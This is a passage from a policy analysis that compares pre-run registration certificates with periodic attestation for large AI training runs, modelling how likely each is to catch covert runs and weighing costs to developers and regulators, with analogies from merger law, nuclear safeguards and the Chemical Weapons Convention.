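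Timing makes no difference for a run large enough to be banned outright. A run of 10^25 FLOP would violate MIRI's draft treaty whatever its developer had filed, and an inspector who found one could recognize the violation without checking a register. The timing of filings therefore matters most for runs that are large enough to report but still legal.

A register also helps only if officials can tell the suspected run from the listed ones. A company with a certified run on the same campus could claim that the engineer had seen that one, and the authority would have to compare the dates and the number of chips. Declared activity has helped conceal covert activity before. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that Iraq ran part of its large covert nuclear weapons programme, revealed after the 1991 Gulf War, close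 to the open research that international inspectors were monitoring.

### A simple model

A rough calculation shows how large the advantage of a register could be. Assume that a covert run starts on a random date and lasts 90 days, and that each day there is a 0.5 percent chance that the authority receives evidence identifying the company and the run. That chance is the same under either rule. An attestation is due 30 days after each 91-day quarter and must list every large run under way, even one that has just begun. The authority catches a run in time if, before the run ends, it has the evidence and the company has broken a reporting rule.

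With a register, the evidence alone is enough. The chance that it arrives within 90 days is 1 - e^(-0.005 × 90) = 1 - e^(-0.45), or about 36 percent.

With quarterly attestation, the report covering the start of the run must also be due before the run ends. That report is due 121 days after the quarter began, so a 90-day run is still going on the due date only if it started at least 31 days into the quarter. Of the 91 possible start dates, 60 meet this condition, or about 66 percent. The chance that both conditions are met is 0.36 × 0.66, or about 24 percent.

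An annual attestation due 90 days after the year ends has no chance of catching a covert run while it is under way, because even a run that starts on 31 December is over by the time the report is due.

An authority can close much of this gap if it has the power to demand answers at any time. Suppose it can require a company to state within 14 days whether it is training a large model. A company with a covert run must then admit it, lie or refuse to answer. If the company admits the run, it may escape punishment, but the run is no longer covert.

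| Length of run | Certificate required | Quarterly attestation only | Quarterly attestation, plus answers on demand within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | 0% | 8% |
| 60 days | 26% | 9% | 22% |
| 90 days | 36% | 24% | 35% |
| 180 days | 59% | 59% | 59% |

For a 90-day run, the power to demand answers is almost as useful as a register. For a run of 121 days or more, the register has no advantage in this model, because at least one attestation always falls due during the run. The register matters most for short runs, which a developer with many chips can manage more easily.

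A demand warns the company, a drawback that the table leaves out. Managers would have two weeks to delete logs or prepare a story. With a register, inspectors could arrive unannounced and already know that the run was unlawful.

The 0.5 percent is invented, since nobody has data on how often evidence of covert training comes to light. At 0.1 percent a day, the chances for a 90-day run would be 9 percent with a register and 6 percent with quarterly attestation. At 2 percent a day, they would be 83 and 55 percent. The ratio between the two stays the same, so it is more useful than either percentage.

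The 24 percent figure assumes that a company must list even runs that have only just begun. If it had to list only runs that had already passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of the quarter, a developer with 20,000 H100s could omit any run it had started in the quarter's last 15 days, and the figure would fall to about 18 percent. Attestations should therefore cover every run that has passed the threshold or that the company expects will pass it.

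### A developer who knows the calendar

The least realistic assumption is that covert runs start on random dates. A developer that starts a 90-day run in the first month of a quarter will finish before the attestation is due, so the chance of catching the run through attestation falls from 24 percent to zero. The chance with certification stays at 36 percent, because the deadline for a certificate moves with the launch. If the authority could demand answers, it would still have a 32 percent chance, from evidence that arrives in the first 76 days.

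Game theorists have studied this problem for decades. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models a factory owner who chooses when to start breaking a rule and an inspector who may make one secret inspection during a fixed period. A final inspection at the end of the period always finds any violation. The inspector's loss is proportional to the time between the violation and its discovery.

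If the inspector always came halfway through the period, the owner could start cheating at once or just after the visit, and either way would have half the period before discovery. The inspector does better by choosing the date at random. When the inspection never misses a violation and never raises a false alarm, the best strategy reduces the average delay before discovery to 1/e of the period, about 37 percent. Under this strategy, the inspector becomes steadily more likely to come as the period goes on, but never comes in the last 37 percent, when the final inspection is near. The owner also has to randomise, and starts cheating on the first day with a probability of 37 percent.

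Over a 91-day quarter, choosing the date at random would cut the delay from about 45 days to 33. But if the inspection misses half of all violations and never raises a false alarm, Rothenstein and Zamir's formula gives an average delay of 61 percent of the period, or 55 days.

An AI authority should therefore combine fixed attestation dates with unannounced requests that give the certifying officer a few days to state whether any large run is under way. The delays would be longer than those in the game, because a quarter-end attestation is far from a perfect inspection, but a developer would no longer have a safe month in which to start. Unannounced visits would also help under a certificate rule, since an inspector who found a large run under way would only need to check it against the register.

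### Finding hidden chips

How often the authority receives evidence, which the calculation has so far taken as given, depends largely on whether it knows about the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as compute thresholds drop.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is cooling equipment on a scale unusual for such a modest-sized building. Smaller data centres can use the same kinds of cooling units as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated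 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could complete a run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold. A cluster of 1,000 would need almost ten months to reach 10^25 but only a month to reach 10^24. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a threshold like the EU's, although they could miss a cluster that trained for several months. They would do little to enforce MIRI's limits.

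Sales records cover more of the world's chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One percent of that million would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

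Even a known owner may have chips in unknown places. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered only 15 percent of the chips, although Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites and a full search would find more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining images with other sources, because permits and company publications aren't reliable enough alone.

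These estimates mostly assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They also caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that their methods can work without the suspected country's cooperation. States with weak agencies could rely on the findings of stronger ones, but would have to trust them.

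For a hidden cluster, the timing of training reports matters less than whether the owner had to register the chips. If a treaty requires registration, an unregistered cluster is a violation as soon as someone finds it, whatever it is computing. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in MIRI's own draft treaty, which exempted small clusters from registration. A developer could have spread a training run over many of these clusters, and if inspectors found one, its owner could have denied doing anything wrong.

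MIRI closed the gap by adding a limit on the chips' total memory to the existing limit on their speed. It estimates that a developer would now need five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money. More sites would require more technicians, any of whom might reveal the run. Each cluster above the new limit would also be a violation in itself.

### Witnesses, records and signed denials

Evidence can also arrive after a run ends. By then there are invoices, job logs and a finished model, and more people know about the run, including some who have left the company. If the daily chance of evidence in the simple model fell from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent when training ended, the authority would have a 52 percent chance of hearing about a 90-day run within a year of its launch. If the daily chance stayed at 0.5 percent, the figure would be 84 percent.

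This later evidence works under both rules, since a run missing from the register is still a violation a year later. By then, the register no longer has an advantage in speed. But unlike a missing certificate, a false attestation gives the authority a signed denial that a witness can contradict.

An engineer who worked on a run would recognise a false attestation on reading it, but may not know whether the company filed a certificate, especially if the register is confidential. Under a certificate rule, the authority could let employees ask anonymously whether a run is on the register. An attestation also shows investigators which officer to question and which period's logs to request.

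Scher and colleagues expect some people involved in secret runs to be worried about the dangers themselves, which would make them more willing to report. The possibility of being reported may also deter managers, who can't be sure which colleagues are worried. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and think governments could set them up within a year. Such programmes could offer asylum and reporting channels that work even under heavy state surveillance. Scher and Thiergart also rate it as highly feasible for international inspectors to interview employees in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

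*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further, proposing that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to work on a covert AI project, even on a superior's orders. Intelligence agencies would look for unusual chip rentals in financial records, and undercover officers would test whether chip owners would rent to an illegal project. None of these measures depends on when companies file, but an investigator who discovers a large rental can act sooner if a list of the runs that might explain it already exists.

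### Stopping a run before it starts

Certificates could also prevent some covert runs, if cloud companies had to see one before renting out enough chips for a run above the threshold. The developer would receive a number when it filed, and the cloud company would check that the number was on the register and that the dates and quantity of chips matched. Attestation can't provide this check, because a customer's latest report wouldn't show what the customer planned to train next.

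Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would require cloud companies to check their customers. Only ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* combines these checks with approval before training.

Such a check wouldn't affect developers that own their chips, and others might try to avoid it by splitting their rentals among several suppliers. It could still be worth having. Suppose a quarter of planned covert runs needed rented chips and the check stopped half of those. It would then prevent one run in eight, a benefit about as large as the 12-point difference between a register and quarterly attestation for a 90-day run. If the authority caught 36 percent of the remaining runs in time, it would have stopped or caught 44 percent in total. The proportions are guesses, but they show that prevention could matter as much as faster detection.

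### When American companies stopped giving notice of mergers

American merger law offers some evidence on what advance notice achieves. Before 1976, competitors often merged quietly, hoping the government wouldn't find out until it was too late to separate them. El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*). Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and wait, usually 10 to 30 days, before completing them.

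In 2001, Congress raised the size above which companies had to notify officials of a merger, from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. The change didn't affect which mergers were legal, and officials could still challenge a small one if they heard about it. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change as a natural experiment. He compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notice, before and after 2001. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. If companies had been holding back because officials would notice, any increase after 2001 should appear among newly exempt mergers between competitors.

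After some mergers were exempted from advance notice, notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply, by about 324 a year, according to Wollmann (2018) in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*. The estimate barely changed when he left out the largest mergers or the software industry. The companies' response suggests that most of the benefit of advance notice had come from deterring mergers.

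Stapp accepts that the change increased mergers but doubts that it did harm, because Wollmann's industry categories are much broader than the markets in which companies compete and the data can't separate harmful mergers from useful ones. Some companies may have merged simply because it had become cheaper. The government also blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, in a sample of more than 57,000, which is too few to show whether the change affected how often it blocked them.

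Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism. It examined about 4,000 changes of ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of which required notice. When a notified purchase would have left a local market with very little competition, regulators made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90 percent of cases. They almost never did so for exempt purchases with the same effect. Patients' survival rates fell by two percentage points at clinics where an exempt purchase had greatly reduced competition.

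Neither study compares advance notice with a later report, because most exempt mergers never had to be reported to the competition authorities. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) comes closer to that comparison. American securities law requires a listed company to announce an acquisition promptly after completing it if the price is at least 10 percent of the company's own assets. Barrios and Wollmann compared acquisitions just above and just below that threshold. Among acquisitions exempt from advance notice, the share that were announced rose by 34 percent at the threshold, and the share that were between competitors fell by 11 percent. The share between competitors did not fall in this way among acquisitions that the government already knew about.

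So a report that comes after the event can also deter companies, at least when officials have no earlier notice, which is encouraging for periodic attestation. But these announcements were due right after each purchase, much sooner than a quarterly report, and they were public, so customers and rivals could react to them too.

Companies must also report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year. Barrios and Wollmann used these totals to calculate that companies had completed $2.3 trillion of undisclosed mergers between 2002 and 2016. Annual totals can therefore reveal that deals are missing, and reconciliation might do the same for compute, but the researchers found this gap years later.

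The simple model may overrate attestation because it assumes that evidence is equally likely to arrive under both rules. Without a duty to give notice, a developer could lawfully keep a run quiet until the next attestation. Many companies apparently avoided publicity for their mergers once they no longer had to notify officials. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that after 2001, mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50 percent relative to those with published prices.

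The direction of these results probably carries over to AI, because authorities rarely investigate what they don't know about and companies take this into account, but the size of the effect doesn't. The companies in Wollmann's studies obeyed the filing rules and responded to a legal exemption, while the developer of a covert run would break the rules. Merger regulators could also try to block a deal, so a rule that only required notice of training would probably deter less. They received more than 1,700 merger notices a year, whereas an AI authority that expected twenty certificates could watch each company much more closely.

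### Detecting soon or detecting at all

Nuclear inspectors have long had to choose between finding violations quickly and being sure of finding them eventually. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a two-part inspection goal. Its inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, over an accounting period, usually a year. They must also visit often enough to notice a sudden diversion of that amount in good time.

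How quickly detection must happen depends on how long it would take to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a goal of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. The goals can be longer in a country where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared material. The 2022 glossary defines detection time more flexibly, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon.

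For AI, the equivalent is roughly the length of the training run, because the developer can use the model as soon as training ends. To meet the same standard for a 90-day run, a report covering its first day would have to be due within 90 days. A quarterly attestation with a one-month deadline can take 121 days. Monthly reports due 15 days after each month would take at most 46 days, and in the simple model they would give the authority the same 36 percent chance as a register. For a 30-day run, even monthly reports would be due before training ended only about half the time.

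The nuclear agency also sets targets for how likely its accounting checks are to detect a diversion. The 2001 glossary sets the high level at 90 percent and the low level at 20 percent. The model's 24 and 36 percent are much closer to the low level, so an authority that relied only on chance evidence would have weak protection, whichever filing rule it chose.

In practice, the IAEA gives more weight to whether it would detect a diversion at all than to how quickly, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017). Jennekens and Lovett (1989) report in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* that specialists disagreed widely over whether to spend more on faster detection or on more sensitive methods. Many member states cared more about assurance that no material was missing than about deterring diversion through the risk of early discovery.

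An AI authority with few inspectors would face a similar choice between following up leads immediately and auditing past compute thoroughly. It would have more reason to favour speed, because a finished model is much easier to copy and hide than plutonium.

No calculation can determine how much risk of missing a covert run is acceptable. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests would need. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides couldn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

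## What does each timing cost developers and regulators?

Under a filing rule, developers spend staff time and give up some secrecy, and the government pays the people who read the filings. Chips sit idle only if a company has to wait before it trains, but for a large developer that is by far the biggest expense. Attestation takes more staff time than certification because an officer has to inquire into all of the company's computing. Certification exposes more valuable secrets, since a plan is more useful to a rival than a report on a finished run. The government's costs depend mainly on whether officials must approve each run and on how low the threshold is.

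### Preparing the filing

The closest official estimate comes from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly AI reports (Federal Register, 2024). The department estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The hypothetical developer's run took 57.6 million chip-hours, worth about $170 million at rental prices in late November 2026, so a year of reports would add 0.04 percent to the cost of that run.

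This forecast was for a rule that never took effect, and it may be too low. Answering the department's follow-up questions about security and testing would probably have taken most of the hours, since the notification was only an email.

An attestation modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would take longer, because many colleagues would have to check their records before the officer could state that there were no other large runs. If 30 managers each spent two days a quarter on this, it would take 1,920 hours a year, almost six times the department's figure, but would still cost less than $400,000. A pre-run certificate needs fewer people, because the engineers have already worked out the number of chips, the dates and the compute budget.

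The work a filing takes seems to depend more on what it must contain than on when it is due. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that review American mergers, estimated that companies spent an average of 37 hours on a merger notification and that a longer form would take 105. The new form required more documents and written explanations, but the waiting period stayed the same. Similarly, a company could complete a certificate listing a training run's compute, purpose, place and dates in a few days, while a safety case or MIRI's package of code and data might take a team weeks.

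*Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, called the quarterly schedule too heavy a burden for both the companies and the officials who would have to review the reports quickly. It asked for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days, instead of 30, to answer questions.

Halving the number of reports would save each of 15 companies at most 167 hours a year, by the department's estimate. Annual reports would also make it much less likely that an attestation falls due while a 90-day covert run is still under way. A company with 60 days to answer could be two-thirds of the way through such a run before officials learned much about it. That is a lot of oversight to give up to save each company a few weeks of one employee's time. CCIA's point about the officials is stronger, because quarterly reports are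 of little use if nobody reads them before the next ones arrive.

### Waiting for an answer

If a developer must leave 100,000 H100-equivalents idle while an authority reviews its plan, the chips cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, or $144 million over 30 days.

Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price for an H100 in late 2025 but is now too low. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November. The figure also depends on whether one measures actual transactions or advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transactions averaged $2.74 in mid-October,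 while the median advertised price was $3.53.

| Price used | Per H100-hour | 100,000 chips idle for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | $2.00 | $144 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $169 million |
| Transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $197 million |
| Rental price, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $212 million |
| Advertised median, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $254 million |

A company that rents 100,000 chips would probably sign a long contract at close to the lower prices. In April, the middle half of one-year contract prices ran from $2.10 to $2.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Newer chips cost more to leave idle, even for the same capacity. A B200, the H100's successor, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November and is about 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit precision. That works out to $4.14 an hour per H100-equivalent,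 so leaving the same capacity idle for the month would cost almost $300 million.

These figures assume that the chips sit idle and that the developer is otherwise ready to start, and neither is likely. The chips could serve customers, run smaller experiments or be rented to another company for a few weeks. SemiAnalysis has listed on-demand H100s as sold out since February 2026, so the shortage that raised prices also makes a short-term renter easier to find. The developer can also file while it is still installing chips, cleaning data and running tests, and the part of the review that overlaps with this work costs it nothing.

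The cost of waiting is therefore roughly:

daily cost of the chips × days of review left once everything is ready × share of the chips' value lost

If the company files 20 days before it is ready, a 30-day review delays it by 10 days. If other work recovers 70 percent of the chips' value during the delay, the review costs $7.08 million × 10 × 0.3, or about $21 million at the November price. That is a tenth of the $212 million in the table. The 70 percent is a guess, and it would be lower for a cluster with no customers to serve.

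The hypothetical developer, with its 20,000 chips, would lose little at launch. A 30-day review would have made it wait two extra days, at a cost of $2.8 million if the chips stood idle. The ten-day wait to extend the run in May would have cost about $14 million. An authority that wants to limit waiting costs should therefore answer requests to extend a run faster than requests to begin one.

Notification delays a run only if the law sets a minimum period between filing and launch, and even then the developer knows the earliest date it can start. Under authorization, the developer can't be sure of a start date, because officials may ask for more documents or refuse. Attestation never delays a run, because it happens afterwards.

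### Two 30-day reviews in other fields

American law already makes companies wait, usually for 30 days, after they notify the government of a planned large merger or send the Food and Drug Administration a plan to test a new drug on people. They may go ahead if officials don't object in time, as under the version of MIRI's draft treaty published with the book.

Officials rarely object. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported 3,152 mergers, and the two merger agencies demanded more information about 47 of them, or 1.5 percent, which extends the wait, often by many months. The drug agency intervenes more often. Two of its doctors, Lapteva and Pariser (2016), studied a year of new applications and found that the agency had put about 9 percent on hold in the first 30 days. The company usually has to fix a problem with the drug or the trial's design before starting the trial, so many of these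 trials eventually go ahead.

A 30-day review can work for thousands of filings a year if officials can quickly recognise the ones that need attention. Merger officials have decades of cases to compare, and drug reviewers have results from animal tests. Reviewers of an AI training plan would have much less evidence, because the model doesn't exist yet. Within a month, they could check the model's planned size and the security of its data centre, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the finished model would be dangerous.

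### Giving away secrets

A certificate may reveal that a company is about to train a model ten times as large as its last one, months before its competitors would otherwise find out. By the time an attestation is due, the model may already be on sale. The difference is smaller for long runs, because a quarterly attestation must cover runs still in progress.

The risk also depends heavily on what the filing contains. A compute budget reveals a company's ambitions, while training code could help a rival match them. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked companies how to store it. The Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing it unless the President decided that secrecy was contrary to the national defence. A single file on every large planned run would still be a very attractive target for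 spies and hackers.

Companies may respond by leaving information out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, analysed OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which would let developers redact their public reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan finds these categories broad enough to cover almost anything and suggests that developers also file a complete version confidentially with a regulator. For training runs, the authority could publish only the number of certificates it holds. It would still have to protect the register and employ trustworthy staff.

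### How many runs would need a filing?

Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how many models developers would train in 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, raising the total from 45 to 77, and 17 above 10^26, raising the total from 7 to 24. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 20 new models above 10^26 in 2026, though its range for the total at the start of 2027 runs from 10 to 80.

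An authority would receive somewhat more filings than the number of models Epoch AI counts. Epoch AI counts a model and its later post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one, and it can count only publicly known models. Developers would also file for failed runs, for models they keep to themselves, and perhaps for each stage of post-training.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning warn that the data are poor at that level. Counts at higher thresholds allow a rough estimate. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and knew of at least 324 above 10^23, so lowering the threshold a hundredfold raised the count about tenfold. If that pattern continued, there would have been about 1,000 published models above 10^22, with perhaps several hundred more each year.

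But most runs of that size never lead to a published model. From April to June, the hypothetical developer had 950,000 chip-days left over from its certified run. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes only about 293 chip-days at 40 percent utilisation. If a tenth of the leftover chip-days went into such runs, the company would start about 325 of them in the quarter, or 1,300 a year. Ten similar companies would start 13,000 a year. MIRI's draft would reduce this number by counting a large hyperparameter search as one run. It would also close or monitor much of the industry, so nobody can say how many small runs would remain.

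The table below assumes that a team of four officials spends a month on each filing and can therefore review 12 a year. Run costs are based on H100s at $2.95 an hour each and 40 percent utilisation.

| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | New runs in 2026 | Officials needed to review each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $207 million | 17 to 20 | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $21 million | About 32 | 12 |
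| 10^22 FLOP | $21,000 | Hundreds to more than 10,000 | 170 for 500 runs, 3,300 for 10,000 |

Case-by-case review is clearly feasible at the two higher thresholds, even if the true number of filings is three times the estimate. At 10^22 it would need an agency of hundreds or thousands of people with skills that AI companies pay very well for. At that threshold, an authority would have to approve whole classes of runs in advance, or check most filings automatically and examine a sample.

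The number of attestations depends less on the threshold, because each company signs one a quarter however many runs it does. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, who would together sign 48 attestations a year, more than the 32 certificates expected at the same threshold. But a company with 1,300 small runs would sign only four a year, each with a list of runs attached, and auditors could choose which runs to examine. Training would continue even if the auditors fell behind.

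A shortage of staff does more damage when an authority must give its consent. Developers face delays if they have to wait for a reply, but if they can proceed once a deadline passes, dangerous runs may start unexamined. Khan raises the second problem with OpenAI's proposal, which would let a company release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the testers' capacity. A deadline before training would have the same effect. Developers could pay for the extra staff through fees. Companies pay between about $30,000 and more than $2 million per filing under American merger law, depending on the size of the deal, and even the higher sum would be about 1 percent of the cost of a run at 10^26 FLOP.

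The workload at any fixed threshold will grow. Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months and that the European Commission hadn't committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to.

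Kumar and Manning also found that a threshold rising with the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the authority's work manageable, but as algorithms improve, a rising threshold would exempt models as capable as those it once covered. An authority could keep a low threshold for notification and attestation, which need few officials, and reserve approval for the largest runs.

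### When is it better to act before the harm?

Economists have a well-developed theory of when a government should control a risky activity in advance and when it should let the courts punish harm afterwards. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in that choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether victims could sue successfully, and how much each system costs to run.

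The strongest argument for controlling training in advance is that a developer may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, its next model has some chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a month of extra safety checks would reduce that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. For society, the checks are worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it owns, so for the company they are worth only 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. If 100,000 chips stand idle during that month, the checks cost $212 million. The company would skip them, although society would gain almost five times what they cost. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the company is already risking everything it has. A prison sentence for the certifying officer might, since it doesn't depend on the company's wealth.

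This argument doesn't apply to smaller harms. If a model could do at most $10 billion of damage, a company worth $100 billion could pay for all of it and would have the right incentive to be careful, as long as victims could prove their case. That may be difficult, because someone harmed by a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used, and copies of a stolen model could cause damage for years after the company that trained it had closed. Shavell's theory favours advance control in such cases too.

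His condition about knowledge, by contrast, favors attestation afterwards. Developers know their code, data and test results far better than officials do, so an authority that must approve a run could easily forbid a safe one or approve a dangerous one. But developers are often surprised by their own models, so their advantage is smaller before training than after it. Governments also have some information that companies lack, such as classified intelligence about who wants to steal or misuse a model. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or how far a system can improve itself. If neither side can assess these risks, an authority has little basis for case-by-case approval, though it could still set a limit on compute.

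Shavell's last condition, the cost of running the system, usually favours the courts, because they act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also has to examine harmless projects. The difference hardly matters at 20 or 30 filings a year but matters a great deal at 10,000.

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it was less careful than the law required. A company that can't predict what a court will require may take too little care or too much. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) found that a minimum standard set in advance can correct this, and that the minimum should be lower when courts also punish harm afterwards than when it is the only safeguard.

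This kind of uncertainty is severe for AI because courts have almost no precedents on what counts as a careful training run. The result supports combining a modest requirement before training, such as a certificate and basic security, with liability afterwards. It doesn't fully answer Shavell's point about catastrophic harm, since the threat of liability deters a company only if it could pay the damages.

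Periodic attestation has features of both categories. An officer who hides a run can go to prison even if the model never hurts anyone, but the penalty still comes after the training and can't undo a catastrophe. The theory therefore supports relying on attestation where the possible harm is limited and on some control before launch where it isn't, but it can't provide the FLOP threshold between the two.

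### Would the rules protect large companies?

Critics fear that filing rules would keep newcomers out. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's proposal a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. The usual reply is that compute thresholds exempt small businesses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that training the largest models costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers. The Commerce Department likewise concluded that its proposal would affect only well-resourced technology companies.

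Paperwork is a minor expense for runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, since a company that can spend $207 million on a run can afford a few hundred hours of staff time. It matters much more at 10^22 FLOP, where a run costs about $21,000 and a certificate that took 40 hours to prepare would add $8,000, or almost 40 percent.

Waiting for a review would cost a startup more than an established company, because a startup has no customers to serve with its idle chips. A startup renting 20,000 H100s would lose up to $42 million in a 30-day review, which would add a quarter to the cost of the hypothetical developer's run. An established company that could recover 70 percent of that by serving customers would lose less than $13 million. Startups can reduce the difference by filing early, and chips are so scarce that they probably have to reserve capacity well ahead anyway. An authority could also end the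 review early for simple cases, as American merger officials are allowed to do.

Omaar, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected that compute thresholds may miss very capable models and could hinder innovation by burdening open-source projects. Both objections are reasonable, but they call for opposite changes, because a lower threshold would catch more of the capable small models and also burden more open-source projects. Requiring only a short notification from smaller developers would ease this conflict, since a volunteer project could send one without hiring a lawyer.

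Delay would harm research most at low thresholds. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about seven hours. A researcher who had to wait 30 days for permission would wait about a hundred times as long as the run takes, and might need the result before designing the next experiment. MIRI would accept this delay because it wants progress to slow down, but a government that only wants to know about large runs has no reason to impose it.

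A company at the frontier can file for its next run while the current one is still training, so a fixed waiting period would slow research less than its length suggests. If every company waits equally long, none gains on the others. But a developer in a country outside the treaty could gain on all of them, and would gain more if reviews were long or unpredictable.

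## How do existing treaties divide advance notice from later reports?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare what certain chemical plants will do next year and what they did last year. It is the closest working example of a system that uses both advance notice and later reports. Nuclear and missile agreements mostly rely on one or the other, and several have operated while the parties were openly hostile.

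### A forecast and a record for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses and Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry, but a weapons programme could use either kind.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare every site that made, processed or consumed more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the previous three years, or that expects to do so in the next year. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the amount between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The state sends its declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's treaty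 body.

Companies own most American plants, so federal regulations require these companies to report to the Commerce Department first. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 2 to Part 713* sets the reporting dates for Schedule 2 chemicals. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists the same dates for Schedule 3.

| Declaration | Company to Commerce Department | State to OPCW, for Schedule 2 |
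|---|---|---|
| Activity expected next year | 3 September | 60 days before the year begins, or 2 November |
| Activity planned after that | 15 days before it starts | 5 days before it starts |
| Activity in the past year | 28 February | 90 days after the year ends, or 31 March |

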